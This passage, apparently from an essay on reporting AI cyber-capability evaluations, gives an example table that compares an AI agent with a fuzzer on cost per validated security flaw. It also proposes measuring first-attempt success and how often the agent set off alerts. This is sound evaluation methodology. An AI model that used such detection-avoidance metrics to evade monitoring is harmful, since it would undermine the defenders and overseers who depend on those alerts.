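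| Spending cap | 5 million tokens, or $25, per run; 20 of 100 runs reached it |
| Validated findings by severity | Agent: 2 critical, 3 high, 4 low. Fuzzer: 1 high, 3 low |
| Overlap with the comparator | The agent found 3 of the fuzzer's 4 flaws and 6 others |
| Interval | 3 to 7 more findings than the fuzzer, or $429 to $1,000 per extra finding |
| Result under a pre-AI baseline | 5 more findings than the fuzzer, for $600 each |
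| Result under a post-AI baseline | The same number as a competitor's open model, for $500 less |

Because of the overlap, the $600 price applies only to a group that would use the agent instead of the fuzzer. A group that had already run the fuzzer would pay $5,000 for six new flaws, or about $833 each.

For attackers who can't risk detection, the evaluator should add the chance of success on the first attempt and how often the agent set off alerts. For a task that the model never solved, the evaluator reports total spending instead of the cost per success. Evaluators who haven't measured something should note that in the entry and explain why, much as STREAM requires for a missing human baseline.

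Developers could fill in some of these rows almost immediately, because they already know how many tokens their tests used and what limits they set. The comparator takes more work, but it doesn't always require human testers. In this example, the group's best non-AI alternative is a fuzzer, so the evaluator could complete the whole table without hiring anyone to search for flaws.
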